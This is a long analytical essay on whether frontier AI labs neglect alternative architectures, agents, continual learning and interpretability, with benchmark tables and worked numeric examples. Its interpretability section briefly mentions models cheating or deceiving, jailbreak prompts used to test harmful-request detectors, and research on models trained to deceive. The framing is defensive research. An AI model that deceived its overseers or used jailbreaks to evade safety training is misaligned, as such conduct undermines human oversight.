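A hybrid keeps full attention in some layers and uses a method that needs less computation in the others. The cleanest recent comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which tested a hybrid against the institute's transformer, Olmo 3. Both models had 7 billion parameters and were compared over 6 trillion tokens of training. The hybrid did better in every area tested after a late stage of training, and was also better at retrieving information from long texts. *Every Attention Matters* likewise found that hybrids predicted text better than a pure transformer for the same training compute, even with seven linear-attention layers for each layer of full attention.

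Designers still have to decide which layers keep full attention, and converting the wrong ones can hurt performance, according to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026). There are more than 10 million ways to place eight full-attention layers in a 32-layer model. Linear layers may also be limited in what they can do. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, in the setting it analyses, even exponentially more linear layers bring only a marginal gain if there are few full-attention layers.

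Chinese companies have taken hybrids furthest. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as Olmo Hybrid. Three quarters of its attention layers use Moonshot's own form of linear attention. Moonshot reported that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much improvement per unit of compute as its previous model. But K3 also has better training data, new connections between layers and a more selective use of its parameters, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain comes from linear attention.

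Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the best models then available from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that it lagged in mathematics and was far behind in an independent British test of hacking skills. The labs also differ in data, compute and training methods, so K3's architecture may not be what caused these gaps.

K3 doesn't fit well with the idea that a race stops labs from changing their architecture. Moonshot has many strong competitors and probably less compute than the American labs. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, estimated that the company has thousands of Nvidia's older Hopper chips but can't deploy the newest systems widely. A lab in that position has a strong reason to want a design that needs less compute. In the economic models, racing discourages work that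 takes a long time to produce benefits, but Moonshot put its linear attention into its main product about nine months after publishing it.

The large American companies also modify attention. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use full attention in only some of their layers, as does Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In gpt-oss and Gemma 4, the other layers use a sliding window, so each token in those layers attends only to nearby text. The change is modest because those layers still use attention, but it shows that neither company treats the 2017 design as fixed.

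According to hfviewer, 29% of the new models in its catalogue had linear-attention layers in the quarter when K3 came out, up from almost none a year earlier. The catalogue covers models with public designs and counts a student's experiment the same as a major release, so the trend is more informative than the exact share.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies in Epoch AI's comparison, instead went back to full attention. Its 2025 model MiniMax-Text-01 was a hybrid with linear attention, but M2, a later model with 230 billion parameters, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids had matched full attention on the common tests of the time, but at a larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning.

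Sun's team then developed a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they didn't know whether the test would still be a good guide for larger models. He wrote that harder tasks require far more compute to show a statistically reliable difference between two designs, which is ironic because people study more efficient attention to save compute. Training curves such as those in *Every Attention Matters* are therefore limited evidence, since a hybrid may predict text better on average and still do worse on the few passages that require difficult reasoning.

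MiniMax also tried converting M2 into a hybrid with sliding windows. The table below shows some of the results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The first four rows are scores from before the models learned to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and the last three are from afterwards.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
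| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating with reference material in the prompt | 60 | 45 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service for a shop | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service for a telecoms company | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid did only slightly worse on short texts and even scored higher on a few tests, but it did much worse on most long texts. A company that sells agents can't easily accept that trade. However, MiniMax added the windows after training the model with full attention. Sun thinks that such models learn early in training how to attend to earlier text, and that later training hardly changes this. The experiment therefore shows that this conversion failed, but it is weaker evidence about models trained as hybrids from the start, such as K3.

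Sun's other reason was software. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors, and it didn't yet work well with two standard ways of saving time. One reuses earlier computation when several requests begin with the same text, and the other has a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. He expected engineers to solve all these problems. LMSYS (2025) read MiniMax's decision as a practical choice rather than a rejection of more efficient attention.

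That reading has held up well. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention, in which each token attends only to the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. DeepSeek had released a model with its own version in late 2025. A small component scores the earlier tokens, and the model then computes full attention only over those with high scores. If it selects 2,000 tokens out of 100,000, it makes 2% of the full attention comparisons. DeepSeek roughly halved its prices as a result, according to Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?*. But the component must still score every earlier token, so some of the computation grows quadratically with the length of the text.

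One company's bad result can also discourage others. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025) wrote that his team had bet heavily on hybrids and that MiniMax's account made him wonder whether they were about to waste a lot of compute. Within a day of publication, he updated the article to cover Moonshot's linear attention. MiniMax and Moonshot, though competitors, had drawn opposite conclusions, the sort of variety the investors think competition removes.

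### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block several times until it becomes readable text. Google demonstrated an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. Its successor, DiffusionGemma, uses the same process, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*.

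*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a model with 25 billion parameters that writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, usually in about 12 passes per block. Each pass takes nearly three times as long as an ordinary model's but yields about 20 tokens instead of one, so the text appears about seven times as fast. The table compares it with the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size, with its own speed-up technique turned on, and with Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the start-up Inception Labs.

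| | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 69 | 88 | 92 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73 | 82 | 75 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 69 | 77 | 79 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 1,479 | 303 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma scored lower than Gemma 4 on every test in the report. Google made it by retraining Gemma 4 on less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training used, so a diffusion model trained from scratch might do better. But the retrained model can also write one token at a time, and its maths score then rises to 84, so most of the loss in maths comes from writing by diffusion, not from retraining. In programming, retraining caused more of the loss. Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 at maths and programming, but Inception hasn't disclosed its size, and it may be a much larger model.

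The speed advantage also depends on how many requests the system handles at once. An ordinary model wastes much of a chip's capacity when it serves one person, and less when it handles many requests together. DiffusionGemma began to produce less total output than an ordinary model at about 32 simultaneous requests, although Google hadn't yet tuned it for heavy use. A company with hundreds of millions of users can usually fill its chips, so it has less to gain from diffusion than someone running a model on one machine. That would give a large lab a sound commercial reason to keep diffusion as a side project, with or without a race.

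### World models and AMI Labs

Yann LeCun objects to language models mainly because of what they learn to predict. A model that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns its input into a compact description and predicts the next description, leaving out details that are unpredictable or useless. AMI Labs wants to base its world models on JEPA, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

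The results so far are promising but narrow. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before on command. In December 2025, LeCun and several future AMI colleagues published VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that answers questions about images and video. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it performed as well as the best models with 2 billion parameters while using about a third as many operations to produce text. Neither experiment tests whether JEPA can match a leading language model at programming or mathematics, and AMI is aiming first at industrial uses.

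In May 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that one form of JEPA can recover the true variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the guarantee requires those variables to follow a bell curve and the training data to cover the possible situations evenly. In the researchers' tests on a simulated two-joint robot arm, the model recovered about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the data covered the arm's positions evenly, but never more than 50% when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This is a practical problem for AMI, because factory machines spend nearly all their time pursuing goals.

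AMI had no research results of its own when it launched, LeMagIT noted. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch story. It's too early to fault a company founded this year for having no products.

Large labs have pursued world models. Meta paid for most of the early work on JEPA, and at the start of 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for huge models that simulate the world. But Google's models are generative, so they produce the detailed images that LeCun thinks a model should not have to predict. Now that he has left Meta, his approach may well have little support at the largest companies.

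### Modifying the transformer and replacing it

LeCun's V-JEPA 2 and Google's DiffusionGemma are both transformers that keep attention. V-JEPA 2 changes what the model predicts, and DiffusionGemma changes the order in which it writes. Kimi K3 still predicts the next token but replaces most of its attention. A lab could adopt any of these changes without the others, so "new architectures" is too broad a category to describe as wholly neglected or wholly supported.

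Large labs modify the transformer all the time, because a change that makes it cheaper saves them money on the next model. Much less work goes into replacing it more thoroughly, though some of that work happens at Google. At the end of 2024, Ali Behrouz and two colleagues there introduced *Titans*, which adds a memory that keeps learning while the model reads and prioritizes surprising information. They tested it with up to 760 million parameters. A 2025 follow-up, *Nested Learning*, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds, and its test model had up to 1.3 billion parameters. Both projects are exploratory by almost any definition, and they come from a company in the race. But K3 is more than 2,000 times as large as the larger test model, and outsiders don't know whether Gemini uses either idea.

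Universities and start-ups have tried designs that differ more from the transformer, usually at a very small scale. Chong (2025), in *Attention Is Not What You Need*, replaced attention with a geometric method in models of 13 to 18 million parameters. The models came within 10 to 15% of same-sized transformers at predicting text, which is respectable for a new idea but still worse. Pathway, a start-up, built a model with 150 million parameters that solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an early version of the ARC Prize test. A small OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. Pathway's model is impressively cheap, but many models score far higher on that test and can do many other things.

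Sapient Intelligence trained HRM-Text, a model with a billion parameters, for a reported $1,500. One part of the model works slowly on strategy and another works quickly on details. The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch* says that Sapient trained it on only 40 billion tokens of questions with answers, instead of ordinary text. Sapient changed both the architecture and the data, so the low cost can't be credited to the architecture alone.

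Other start-ups don't compete directly with language models. Accelerated Understanding, co-founded by the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar, predicts physical processes with neural operators, a method that doesn't use a transformer, according to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026). Academic groups also build on companies' ideas. *Complex KDA* (2026) studies Moonshot's linear attention using public supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain.

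### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, offered an explanation for why some designs never get far in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example was the neural network itself. Researchers had the central methods by the late 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, when people ran them on graphics chips designed for video games. Google had used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did a similar job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. (Hooker has since co-founded a neolab, Adaption Labs, but she wrote the essay years earlier.)

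Transformers suit today's chips well, and engineers have spent years tuning software for them. Suppose a new design learns 20% more from each calculation, but its immature software gets only 70% as many calculations out of the same chips. A lab would see a result 16% worse than the transformer's and might reject the better design. If engineers improved the software enough to raise that 70% to 95%, the new design would be 14% ahead.

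Sun's complaints about the software for linear attention illustrate this problem, but the large labs are best able to fix it. A 14% gain is worth about $140 million a year to a lab that spends $1 billion on training, and only $700,000 to a start-up that spends $5 million. Moonshot wrote fast software for its own linear attention and published some of it. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of this kind of work, so supporting an unfamiliar design is probably getting easier. Chips take longer to change than software, but even Nvidia, which makes most of them, has built models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

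Trained models create another kind of lock-in. Google started DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 because training from scratch would have cost far more. Verdict reported that Subquadratic, a Miami start-up that had announced a breakthrough in sparse attention, later conceded that it hadn't trained its model from scratch either. Starting from an existing transformer makes a new idea cheap to try, but it favours ideas close enough to the transformer to reuse what it has learned. MiniMax's failed conversion shows how an old design can also spoil a test of a new one.

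For linear attention, the evidence better fits the simpler explanation that the alternatives haven't yet outperformed transformers at scale. Hybrids run on the same chips as transformers and rely on immature software, yet Moonshot trained one, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If hardware were the main obstacle, K3 should not have worked so well. Designers keep some full attention mainly because linear attention's fixed-size memory loses information, and a different chip wouldn't change that.

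For designs further from the transformer, such as Pathway's, the two explanations are hard to separate. These designs haven't outperformed transformers at scale, but nobody has published a test of them at that scale. A lab can reasonably refuse to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a design that has worked only in a tiny model, but there will be no better evidence unless somebody pays for a test of intermediate size.

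### What the labs keep secret

A frontier lab can easily afford such a test. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so a run of Olmo Hybrid's size needs about 175,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s if they run at roughly 40% of their top speed. At the rental prices Epoch AI used, that costs between $260,000 and $530,000. A hundred such runs would cost at most about $53 million, or 0.6% of what OpenAI expected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. The frontier labs have probably tested the better-known alternatives at this size.

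But the labs haven't published the results, and they don't disclose the full designs of their best models. OpenAI might have tested a state-space model with 100 billion parameters and found that it failed. GPT-6.2 Astra might already be a hybrid, or the company might never have looked beyond minor changes to attention. The public record would be the same in each case, and only the last would support Stern. A lab that found a better architecture would also have good reason to hide it from its rivals.

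The open models occasionally show how a lab designs its models, but a lab may choose a different design for a model it gives away. Even specialists at competing companies often have to guess. Sun wrote that MiniMax had tried sliding windows and given up on them before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and that his team was "pretty surprised" by how OpenAI had built it.

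## Agents and continual learning

Stern's claim is easier to check for agents than for architectures, because the frontier labs sell their agents openly but keep their architectures secret. This is also the weakest part of her claim, since agents that write software were already central to the race when she spoke to CNBC in April 2026.

### Coding agents and their revenue

A coding agent reads a program's files, edits them, runs tests and uses the error messages to decide what to change next. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion, over twice the figure at the start of January. The February figure was about 18% of the company's total. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that OpenAI's rival, Codex, was at $1 billion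 in January, and that Cursor, a coding tool from a smaller company, was at about $2 billion.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the company's early focus on coding with putting it at the front of the race. OpenAI, and later Google, turned towards coding in response to Anthropic's rise. Competition therefore drew the labs towards agents. The economic models of racing suggest this should happen when a product is quick to build and customers will pay for it.

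### Longer tasks and teams of agents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people five hours much sooner than they would.

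They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In January 2026, three months before Stern's remarks, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate of about seventeenfold a year.

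The statistics behind these figures are open to dispute. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may have come from models passing through this easier range, but the rise from 50 minutes to nearly five hours is entirely above it.

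In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that such tests favour clear-cut tasks. He cites data on work inside OpenAI, where the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. This gap is a serious problem for forecasts, but slow progress on messy work doesn't mean the labs have lost interest in agents.

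The labs have also put agents to work in teams. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question into parts, has several other agents search for answers at the same time, and combines what they find. On the company's internal test, the team did 90% better than a single agent, but multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a larger experiment in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system, at a cost of about $20,000. To avoid duplicating work, each copy claimed a task by writing a file that the others could see.

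Agents matter to the labs' own research too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A lab that believes this has a reason to improve its agents even if it never sells them.

### What Stern could have meant

The accounts of Stern's remarks by in.gr and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua (*Top developers at Meta, Google, and OpenAI are leaving en masse*) also mention agents, so their inclusion was not one outlet's mistake. If she meant that the labs had cut the share of their resources going to agents as a whole, the public evidence suggests the opposite. Her remark makes more sense for particular kinds of agent.

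Stern may have meant agents for work other than coding. OpenAI postponed its health and shopping agents during the code red. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users of Claude who don't write code brought in less than $75 a month each on average. A speaker at a conference covered in Newcomer's *CVAI London* said the labs' focus on coding tools was leaving audio, vision, video and consumer applications underserved. But Anthropic had launched Cowork for office workers in January 2026, so the labs were already moving into some of this work when Stern spoke.

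Agents also struggle with work that has no clear test of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. But this weakness isn't good evidence that labs neglect the problem, because OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher, which would need good judgement on such work.

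Stern most plausibly meant agents as a research subject, including systems that keep learning from their own actions and may not use a language model at all. Reinforcement learning researchers have used "agent" in this wider sense for decades. If so, her complaint is close to Joël-Carbonell's, and the success of Claude Code doesn't refute it.

Her list may have been out of date. In October 2023, the best model tested on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, fixed only 2% of them. An investor could reasonably have called coding agents a marginal subject that year, but little more than two years later Claude Code had run-rate revenue of billions of dollars. Any list of neglected directions therefore needs a date. A start-up trying to fill a gap may find the largest labs working on the same thing before it has a product.

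### Why models forget

The largest labs are more likely to be neglecting continual learning than agents. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, and the same weights contribute to many different answers. Training on new data can therefore damage what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model with only two weights shows how training on a new example can make a model wrong on an old one. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Suppose it must now learn to output 3 for (1, 0). Training on this example alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is zero. The model is then right on the new example but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but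 training will reach them only if it also includes the old example.

Labs can mix old data with new to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but this adds to the training. If the model needs nine old examples for each new one, learning takes ten times as much compute as training on the new data alone.

Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta's FAIR and the University of California, Berkeley, tried another solution in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model has a layer with a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. The researchers give a high score to slots that the model uses often when it processes new text but rarely when it processes ordinary training text. They then train only the slots with the highest scores and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

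They compared this method with training all the weights and with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. The sparse method learned the new facts as well as the others did, but it lowered scores on a separate test of general knowledge by only 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full training.

The improvement is large, but the researchers tested a small model on learning facts, which may be easier than learning new skills. Even an 11% loss would be a problem for a model that learns continually. If every round of training caused the same proportional loss, the model would keep only 31% of its original score after ten rounds.

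Rich Sutton is more optimistic. He co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm, which keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network so they can learn something new. But Sutton and his colleagues developed the algorithm mainly for a related problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. The algorithm hasn't yet been shown to let a large language model learn for years and keep what it knows.

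### Long contexts and written notes

The frontier labs mostly avoid forgetting by leaving a released model's weights alone. An agent can instead take in a long context (the text it processes at once), write notes for later, or search a collection of documents for relevant passages. One advantage is that a company can correct or delete a note more easily than it can find and remove a fact from a model's weights.

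The founders of Engram, a neolab working on memory and continual learning, described the drawbacks of rereading and searching past text in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Dan Biderman expects people to generate tens of millions of tokens a day. Rereading them all would be expensive and could confuse the model. Searching works only if the agent can identify what to look for. Jessy Lin, who worked on sparse memory before co-founding Engram, gave the example of a model that connects a colleague's research to something it learned earlier, without being asked to search for a link.

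Long contexts also take up a lot of memory on a chip. Biderman said that a model's working memory for one long Wikipedia article can take 80 gigabytes, while all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 100. Many current models store this information more compactly and need several times less memory, though that is still a lot for one article.

Engram wants to train a separate model for each team in a company. It turns the team's documents, conversations and feedback into training examples and trains adapters on them. The model can still search for other information, and Biderman admitted that nobody knows how best to decide what a model should memorise. He said a model trained this way can answer some questions about people and priorities in 100 tokens, while the best frontier models would use 100,000.

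Whether this saves money depends on how often people use the model. Training on a token takes up to three times as much computation as reading it. If Engram goes through 10 million tokens of a company's text five times in training, that could take as much computation as reading 150 million tokens, or answering 1,500 questions at 100,000 tokens each. A large company might ask that many questions in a day, but a small team might take months, and by then many of the facts would have changed.

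Biderman said the large labs were all thinking about memory and continual learning, but more as a product effort, while most of their money and talent went to building one very capable general model. Some of their work is clearly research, including Google's Titans and Nested Learning and Meta's sparse memory method. But OpenAI refused Jerry Tworek's request for more resources for continual learning. The large labs probably put little into the subject compared with their main models, but nobody outside them has the figures to show whether its share of their resources has fallen.

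Labs also have reasons unrelated to competition to be cautious about continual learning. A lab tests a model before release, and the results become less reliable if the weights keep changing afterwards. One fixed model is also easier to maintain than a different one for every customer.

Tworek's company, Core Automation, wants a more fundamental change than Engram does. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports Tworek's view that people have no separate learning mode, and that models will remain limited until they can learn as they go. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers. It plans to start by automating its own research, with small teams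 using agents for work that used to take whole organisations. Its search for alternatives therefore depends partly on good agents, which the large labs are also spending heavily to develop.

### Learning from experience

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earn rewards, so it can outperform the people it might otherwise imitate. Suppose one way to do a task works 80% of the time, another works 40% of the time, and people choose the better one 60% of the time. A model that copies people perfectly will succeed 64% of the time. A system that learns from its results can find the better method, use it every time and succeed 80% of the time.

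David Silver helped develop the best-known examples at DeepMind. AlphaGo first learned the game of Go by imitating human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. MuZero didn't need the rules either, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves.

In an April 2025 paper on what they called the "Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly from experience and would keep adapting to their environment for months or years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Silver was still at Google DeepMind when the paper came out. Fortune (2026) found from company records that his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, dated from November 2025.

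In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the announcement by Ineffable's investor Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that uses no pre-training and no imitation. This is the main way Ineffable's approach differs from the frontier labs' reinforcement learning. The superlearner would discover everything for itself, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs.

| | Reinforcement learning at frontier labs | Ineffable's plan |
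|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A language model that has learned from human text | No human text or examples to imitate |
| Source of rewards | Mainly tasks with answers that a computer can check | The results of its actions in worlds built for learning |
| After training | Weights mostly fixed until the next version | Learning never stops |

The labs have a good reason to start with human text. Suppose a system earns a reward only if it takes 20 correct steps in a row, with ten choices at each step. Choosing at random, it will succeed about once in 100 billion billion attempts. A pre-trained model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in a million. In games like Go, even an untrained system playing against itself wins about half its games, so it has successes to learn from at once. Ineffable needs to build worlds that offer such early successes in other subjects,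 and what its system learns in those worlds must also work outside them.

Silver thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest that any limit is higher than many people expected, since models that started with human text have solved problems that no person had solved. These discoveries don't show that human text is the best starting point, because nobody has tried Silver's alternative with comparable resources.

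Google DeepMind did serious research on learning from experience until at least late 2025. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* that October, described a system that developed a learning rule from the experience of many agents. The rule outperformed those designed by people on a standard set of Atari games. Silver and Junhyuk Oh worked on the project, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Oh is now one of Ineffable's additional co-founders.

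Google still has an interest in how the approach turns out. It was reportedly in talks to invest in Ineffable, and *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business will supply the start-up with chips. The departures have probably weakened Google's own research in this area, but Google hasn't said how many people still work on it.

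## Interpretability

Interpretability, the third research area on Stern's list, gets little attention in the usual story of a race. A better coding agent brings in customers and a better architecture saves compute, but an explanation of why a model behaves as it does may be worth much more to the public than to the lab that paid for it. Dean Ball writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that success would let developers turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, and watch for signs of either while people use it. Nobody can do this reliably yet. All three frontier labs have worked on the problem since 2025, and the clearest cut to this work at any of them followed a disappointing experiment.

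### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model contains layers of neurons, simple units that each compute one number, called an activation, for every token. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and this made it hard to explain a model by finding out what makes each neuron active. Their leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Even a layer of 512 neurons has many combinations available, including 130,816 different pairs.

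A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these combinations. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. One version learns by making the following sum as small as possible:

squared error in the rebuilt activations + λ × number of active features

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

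Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that cats produce the activations (1, 0), cars (0, 1) and bread (1, 1). A text that produces (1, 1) could be about bread, or about a cat and a car. Both explanations rebuild the activations perfectly, but the autoencoder represents the text as bread because that takes one active feature instead of two. It will be wrong about a text that describes a cat in a car, which matters little if such texts are rare.

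Anthropic (2023) tried the method on a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that the researchers trained autoencoders with about 2,000 to 100,000 features. People had been able to make little sense of the neurons, but many of the features had one recognisable meaning.

Researchers then have to label the features and test them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes the whole process on a larger model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, trained an autoencoder on the model's activations during chat conversations and used an automated system to label each feature. Its researchers then identified which features affected a given answer, changed them, and observed how the output changed.

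Another language model usually labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and proposing a description. If the description also predicts the feature's activity in new passages, it is probably good. But that doesn't show that the feature affects the model's behavior, so researchers also test this by changing the feature's activity. In the best-known demonstration, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions, Anthropic set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to an artificially high level, and Claude began bringing the bridge into unrelated conversations.

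### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was "deprioritising" basic research on sparse autoencoders. Stern used the same word a year later. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that the team had worked hard on the method without knowing how well it worked, because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model to compare with the features an autoencoder finds. They decided to test whether autoencoders could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't.

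The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to recognize when a user asks for help with something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

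The simpler method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored over 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts.

No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts properly. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

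The problem arose partly because the autoencoder discarded useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar kinds, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 before. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data reduced the drop only to 0.039.

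Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups were finding much the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks, though the study is not fully independent because two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on it. More recently, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a layer fairly well and still break it into the wrong features.

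This is an unusually well-documented case of a large lab giving a research direction less priority, and the team's stated reasons had nothing to do with rivals. The team cut back on autoencoders but kept working on interpretability, with plans to study the differences between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason step by step. It also suspected that the interpretability field as a whole had put too much into autoencoders. If so, a small research community with few products to sell had concentrated on one method with little pressure from a commercial race.

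A critic could still object that the test demanded practical results too soon, within a year or two. The team assumed that autoencoders should already do something new if they were going to be useful for ambitious purposes. James March thought organisations give up on exploration too early because its returns take longer to arrive. But the field had already spent several years on related ideas, and the linear probe took less compute and was nearly perfect.

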